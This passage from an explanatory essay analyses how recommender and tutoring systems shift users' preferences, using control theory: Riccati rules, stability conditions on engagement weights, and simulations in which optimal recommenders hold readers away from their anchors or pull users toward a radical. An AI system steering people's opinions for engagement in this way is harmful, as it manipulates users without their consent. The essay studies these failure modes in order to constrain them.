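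Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can deal with some kinds of preference change. If the student changes her mind because she has learned something, the system can aim for what she would want if better informed. They call the harder cases "genuine" value change, which comes from drift, a deliberate decision to change or a transformation. After such a change, her new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. To serve the new preferences safely, a designer would have to separate legitimate from illegitimate change, and they say it is not obvious how.

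They propose aligning each system with the standards of its role. A tutor would follow the norms of good tutoring, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it helps people make hard choices without deciding which option is best. It also allows people's values to change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, and refuses to help them harm others.

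For many products, this is more practical than computing D_coh. Teachers and therapists have detailed views about flattery, dependence and when to end the relationship, and most of these also apply to chatbots. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already do something similar. When human raters compare a chatbot's answers, they usually judge whether each answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally want it.

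The proposal requires a good assistant to let values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but somebody must still decide which ways those are. Existing roles can also contain prejudices, such as a careers adviser's belief that senior jobs are not for women. Raters who see one answer at a time can't notice a student becoming dependent over a year. Even a designer who prefers role norms needs a model of how people change to check whether the system is following those norms.

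### Steering people

A deeper objection to this whole approach is that it seems to treat people the way engineers treat rockets and boilers. Engineers use control theory to make these machines do what somebody else has decided, and the model likewise treats a person's values as a state to be steered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who holds that we have a moral duty not to interfere with the "autonomous self-making of others" when they choose transformative experiences. A company that has a target value for its users' θ appears to clearly violate this duty.

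Kanwal and Tran reply that AI systems influence people's preferences whether or not anyone models that influence. They call preventing it "an implausible goal", since any interface makes some choices easier than others. A recommender with no model of its readers still influences their preferences, but its designers don't know how much.

This is a good argument for measuring influence, but it doesn't justify choosing which preferences people should end up with. A company can use the same forecast of how its app will change readers either to avoid changing them or to change them in ways that are profitable. Publishing the forecasts or giving them to an outside auditor would reduce the risk of the second use, though the company would still have the more detailed model.

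Another reply is to change the model so that the person is a controller too. Suppose the anchored reader can make an effort v each day to resist or reinforce the app's influence, for example by looking for other sources:

next x = x + 0.1(u − x) + 0.1(0 − x) + v

If the app always shows articles at 1, the reader settles at 0.5 + 5v, where v is the reader's daily effort. A reader who would rather be at 0.3 can get there with a daily effort of −0.04. If they can manage only −0.02, they end up at 0.4. Ammann's idea of correcting course can therefore be measured by how far the reader can move from where the app would otherwise hold them. They can move up to five times their maximum daily effort in either direction, and a feature that makes resistance harder shrinks this range.

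The designer could then require the app to keep the range above some minimum, and let the reader decide where to settle. This answers much of the objection, because the model no longer needs a target for x. It still needs an estimate of how much effort the reader can make, and it assumes that the reader's wish to be at 0.3 is their own. If the app can change that wish, the reader may stop resisting without losing the ability to resist. Before the app has had much influence, the designer would need to ask readers where they want to be, and later let them revise their answer without the app's help.

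## Solving for a policy and checking that the loop is stable

Once the designer has chosen a law of change, an objective and any limits, they find the policy that scores best on the objective and check that the loop is stable, meaning that the reader's preferences settle when the policy runs. The best policy for an objective can still make the loop unstable.

Few companies build recommenders this way. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that designers have not traditionally treated recommendation as a control problem, and that versions based on reinforcement learning remain largely experimental. The results in this section come from mathematics and simulation.

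### The best rule for a linear law

Linear-quadratic control is the standard method when the law of change is linear and the cost is quadratic. A linear law adds up fixed multiples of the state and the input. A quadratic cost depends on squares and products, so doubling every gap quadruples the cost. Engineers use it to control aircraft and chemical plants.

In continuous time, the anchored reader's law is

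dx/dt = −2x + u

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The anchor at 0 contributes −x and the article contributes u − x. In the daily version each of these pulls covered a tenth of the distance per day, so one unit of time here is ten days.

Suppose for now that the app ignores engagement and minimises a total cost that grows by x² + u² per unit of time. The first term penalises the reader's distance from the centre, and the second penalises strongly slanted articles. If the reader starts twice as far out, every later position and article slant in the best plan doubles, and the total cost quadruples. The lowest total cost from position x is therefore px² for some number p.

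Under the best rule, the cost the app pays at each instant equals the fall in the remaining cost px². Since px² changes at the rate 2px(−2x + u), the best u makes

x² + u² + 2px(−2x + u)

as small as possible, and its smallest value is zero. The expression is smallest at u = −px. Substituting this and dividing by x² gives

p² + 4p − 1 = 0

This is the Riccati equation for the problem. Its solutions are about 0.24 and −4.24. Since a total of squares can't be negative, p is 0.24. The best rule is u = −0.24x. A reader at 0.4 gets an article at −0.09, slightly on the other side of the centre. A more slanted article would bring the reader back faster, but the extra exposure cost would outweigh the gain.

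With many users and topics, p becomes a matrix (a table of numbers), and standard software solves the equation. The rule still multiplies each opinion by a fixed number and adds up the results, so the equation only has to be solved once, before the system runs.

### A recommender built as a controller

Mariano and Frasca apply this method to a social platform. Each user has an opinion on each of several topics, and four things pull on it: the opinions of the user's neighbours in the network, the user's own anchor, the app's recommendation and the user's opinions on related topics. The app chooses a stance for every user and topic. Its cost at each moment combines:

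- a reward for engagement, the opinion multiplied by the stance (xu), which is largest when both are extreme and on the same side
- a penalty on polarisation, x²
- a penalty on deviation, the squared distance from where the opinion would settle if the app only mirrored its users
- a penalty on exposure, u²
- a penalty on differences between the recommendations that connected users receive, which imitates the way real recommenders serve similar items to similar people.

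Each term has a weight. If we write w_D for deviation, w_P for polarisation, w_E for engagement and w_X for exposure, Mariano and Frasca's condition for a well-behaved design is

w_D + w_P > w_E² / (4w_X)

If the weights differ between users or topics, the designer uses the largest engagement weight and the smallest of each of the others.

For a user whose anchor is at 0 and whose opinion is x, the stance that minimises the app's cost is w_E·x/(2w_X). Under the condition, the cost is positive even at this stance unless x is 0, so the app never makes a net gain from a user being away from the centre. Standard theory then guarantees that exactly one best rule exists and that the loop is stable under it.

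### How much reward for engagement the loop can bear

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop may remain stable somewhat beyond it. For a single reader, we can calculate by hand where the loop becomes unstable. Mariano and Frasca do not work through this case, so the calculation below is our own application of their cost function.

With the anchor at 0, deviation and polarisation both come to x². Let their weights add up to 1, let the exposure weight also be 1, and let the engagement weight be w. The cost per unit of time is

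x² − wxu + u²

and the condition becomes 1 > w²/4, or w < 2. The same steps as before give u = (w/2 − p)x and the Riccati equation

p² + (4 − w)p + w²/4 − 1 = 0

The solution that brings the reader back to the anchor is p = w/2 − 2 + √(5 − 2w). Putting it into the rule and the law gives

u = (2 − √(5 − 2w))x and dx/dt = −√(5 − 2w)·x

so the reader returns to the anchor at the rate √(5 − 2w).

We can check this without the Riccati equation. To bring a reader back from x₀ at some rate r, the app must always show u = (2 − r)x. Adding up the cost over all future time gives

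½x₀²[(5 − 2w)/r + r + w − 4]

which is lowest when r² = 5 − 2w, as before.

| Engagement weight w | Article for a reader at 0.4 | Rate of return | Days for the reader's distance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | 2.24 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.73 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 6.9 |
| 2.375 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 13.9 |
| 2.48 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 34.7 |

When w is below 2, the app brings the reader back faster than mirroring would. At w = 2, the cost is (u − x)², the negative of the enjoyment used in earlier sections, so the best app mirrors the reader exactly. Between 2 and 2.5, the app recommends stances further out than the reader's own, and the reader returns more slowly. At 2.375, the best policy is to show articles 1.5 times as far out as the reader. The section on laws of change used this same policy to show that stability depends on the reader.

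The loop remains stable just past w = 2 because the anchor keeps pulling the reader back towards the centre. At that point, an app that mirrors an off-centre reader makes a net gain at each moment, but to hold the reader at x it has to show articles at 2x. This produces a net loss of (5 − 2w)x² per unit of time until w reaches 2.5.

At exactly 2.5, the bracket in the total cost becomes r − 1.5. A slower return always lowers the total, which approaches −0.75x₀² as r approaches zero. But if r is zero, the reader never returns and the total is 0, so the app can't reach the limit and no best rule exists. Above 2.5, holding the reader away from the centre lowers the total for as long as it lasts, so the total has no lower bound.

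The condition is still worth respecting, because the designer may be wrong to assume that the reader has an anchor. If the reader has none and w is below 2, the article is always closer to the centre than the reader, so the reader still returns to 0. If w is 2.375, the reader's distance from the centre instead grows at a rate of 0.5, doubling about every two weeks.

### Best policies that fail

The breakdown at 2.5 is fairly easy to notice, because the equations stop giving an answer. Mariano and Frasca also construct cases in which a best policy exists and opinions run away under it. In a one-topic version of one of these, with invented numbers, the weight on x² is 9, the exposure weight is 1 and the engagement weight is 6. The two sides of the condition are then equal, so it only just fails. The cost is

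9x² − 6xu + u² = (u − 3x)²

An app that always shows articles three times as far from the centre as the reader is has zero cost, the lowest any policy can achieve. Under this policy, though, dx/dt = x, so the reader's distance from the centre doubles every week. The cost still includes penalties on polarisation and exposure, but the reward for engagement cancels them exactly.

In their own version, one user's opinions on two topics influence each other and both grow without limit. In another example, the best rule stabilizes the user's opinion on one topic but lets the opinion on the other grow without limit.

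Their third example was meant to show a cost with a finite lower limit that no policy reaches, like the reader's cost with its limit of 2.5. The example works only if opinions have to return to rest, because otherwise the app can lower the cost without limit by letting one opinion grow. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, July 2026), a follow-up, replaces it with a sound example.

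The July paper also adds a penalty on mismatch, (u − x)², which discourages recommendations far from the user's current view. With weight w_C on this penalty, the condition becomes

w_D + w_P + w_C > (w_E + 2w_C)² / (4(w_X + w_C))

For the reader, this condition is still w < 2, however large w_C is, because mirroring the reader is the first policy to become worthwhile as w rises, and an app that mirrors the reader incurs no mismatch penalty. The penalty does raise the actual breaking point from 2.5 to 2.5 + w_C/2, because holding the reader off-centre requires articles twice as far from the centre as the reader is.

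Anchors away from 0 add a constant pull to the law, and the usual remedy is to add a constant correction to the rule. Mariano and Frasca show that sometimes no such correction exists, and they give an example in which one exists but doesn't help. In the example, ten users discuss two topics, and under the corrected rule their average opinion on the first topic grows without limit while the differences between them settle. An auditor who measured polarisation by how much users disagree with each other could miss this failure.

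### Where the reader comes to rest

A third paper, from September, is Mariano and Frasca's (2026) *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. It shows that when a design meets the condition for good behaviour, the problem splits into two steps. The designer first finds the best resting point, the combination of constant opinions and recommendations with the lowest cost, and then solves an ordinary linear-quadratic problem to find the best way to get there.

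The resting point need not be the anchor. Move the reader's anchor to 0.4 and split the weight of 1 equally, so that half penalises distance from 0 and half penalises distance from 0.4. To hold the reader at x, the app must show articles at 2x − 0.4. The cost of doing so is lowest at

x = 0.4(5 − w)/(10 − 4w)

The reader rests at 0.20 with no reward for engagement and at 0.27 when w is 1. When w is 1.9, which still satisfies the condition, the reader rests at 0.52, further out than their own anchor. The loop is stable there, so if something moves the reader away, the app brings them back.

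In the September paper, Mariano and Frasca also examine how much information the rule needs. The Riccati solution generally makes each user's recommendation depend on every other user's opinions. In their simulation, 20 users with opinions on three topics already require 3,600 multipliers. They therefore restrict the rule so that recommendations for one group of users don't depend on the opinions of groups with no direct links to it. Finding the best restricted rule is hard, so they solve two easier problems instead. One minimises an upper bound on the cost, and the other minimises the average cost over different starting points. Both solutions guarantee a stable loop. In the simulation, the full rule and both restricted rules lead to the same resting point by different paths.

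### Planning again at every step

A Riccati rule may select articles that don't exist. With the anchor back at 0 and w at 2.48, the rule selects an article at 1.08 for a reader at 0.6, although the line ends at 1. The app could show an article at 1 instead, but a rule capped this way is not guaranteed to be the best.

Model predictive control takes such limits into account from the start. At each step, the system uses the law of change to find the best sequence of actions within those limits over a fixed horizon. It carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. The app in the section on influence incentives worked this way, making a new plan every day.

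*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) tests the method on simulated networks whose users follow Friedkin and Johnsen's anchored law. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, and the system shows everyone the same item, as a television channel does. The method penalizes the sum of the squared gaps between the item and each user's opinion. It plans 50 steps ahead, and every plan must end at the best resting point, which lets Sprenger and colleagues prove that opinions converge to that point. They compare the method with a simple recommender that has no model and always shows an item that matches the average of the users' current opinions.

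In 1,000 simulations with 20 users each, the planner's cost was always slightly lower than the simple recommender's. Both moved opinions by similar amounts. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average user settled only 0.5% away from where they would have with no recommender, but the largest shifts were 92.5% with the planner and 91.6% with the simple recommender. These are relative changes, so an opinion that moves from 0.04 to 0.077 counts as a shift of 92.5%. The simple recommender had nothing to gain from planning to change anyone, so its shifts were side effects.

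In a network of six users that included one radical, the planner's cost once opinions had settled was 57% lower than the simple recommender's, and the planner shifted opinions by 24.9% more on average. The radical's opinion is 0 and never changes, and nobody else listens to him. The others start between 0.59 and 0.83 and are only weakly attached to their opinions. Since one item has to suit everybody and the radical won't move, the planner minimises its cost by moving the other five towards him.

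The simple recommender also moves people towards the radical. If five users are at 0.7 and the radical is at 0, the average is 0.58, so the item pulls the five down, which lowers the next average. The other users had cut themselves off from the radical, and the recommender reconnected them to him. The objective has no term for radicalisation. A designer who checked only for convergence would pass both systems.

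### Hidden opinions, wrong laws and bad resting points

Both the Riccati rules and Sprenger and colleagues' planner assume that the system observes every opinion and knows exactly how opinions change. Sprenger and colleagues therefore treat their planner as a benchmark, and expect that with a realistic model it might do worse than the simple recommender.

*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) drops both assumptions once the system is running. The system keeps each user's recommendation constant for a while and estimates the user's opinion from the share of items they click. It estimates how changing one user's recommendation affects everyone's opinions, then adjusts all the recommendations slightly in the direction that should lower the cost. The paper proves that, on average, the system gets close to a point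 that small changes can't improve, and that how close it gets depends on the quality of the estimates.

The system still needs training data that includes people's actual opinions, and it has to wait for opinions to settle before each adjustment. The proof also assumes that any constant set of recommendations leads to a single resting point. That assumption fails for the video viewer with a tipping point, because the same feed can lead either to no habit or to a lasting one.

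The linear law is another weak point. It assumes that an article shifts a reader's opinion more the further it is from that opinion, whereas the strongly opinionated users in Davidson and Ye's simulation barely watch opposing videos. De Pasquale and colleagues note that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them, but the engagement term xu counts this as negative engagement.

Mariano and Frasca list the lack of bounds on opinions and recommendations among their limitations. Adding bounds changes how the breakdown appears. Suppose w is 3, the reader's anchor is at 0 and articles must lie between −1 and 1. Articles at 1 can then hold the reader no further out than 0.5. Holding them there earns the app 0.25 per unit of time; no long-run policy earns more, and only its mirror image at −0.5 earns as much. So the breakdown that appears in the unbounded model as a cost with no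 lower limit would appear in a real product as readers held as far from their anchors as the app can move them, and the loop would look stable in the data.

A loop can also be stable without its resting point being good for anyone. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size. Members of one group have a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation, and members of the other have a 40% chance. Users who receive no recommendation leave, and the newcomers who replace them resemble the users already on the platform. The platform settles into a stable state in which the group with the 40% chance has shrunk to a small share of the users.

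The same is true of a single person. The video viewer's settled habit is a stable resting point. A tutoring loop would also be stable if the student always drifted back to her original indifference to physics, even though the tutor would have taught her very little.
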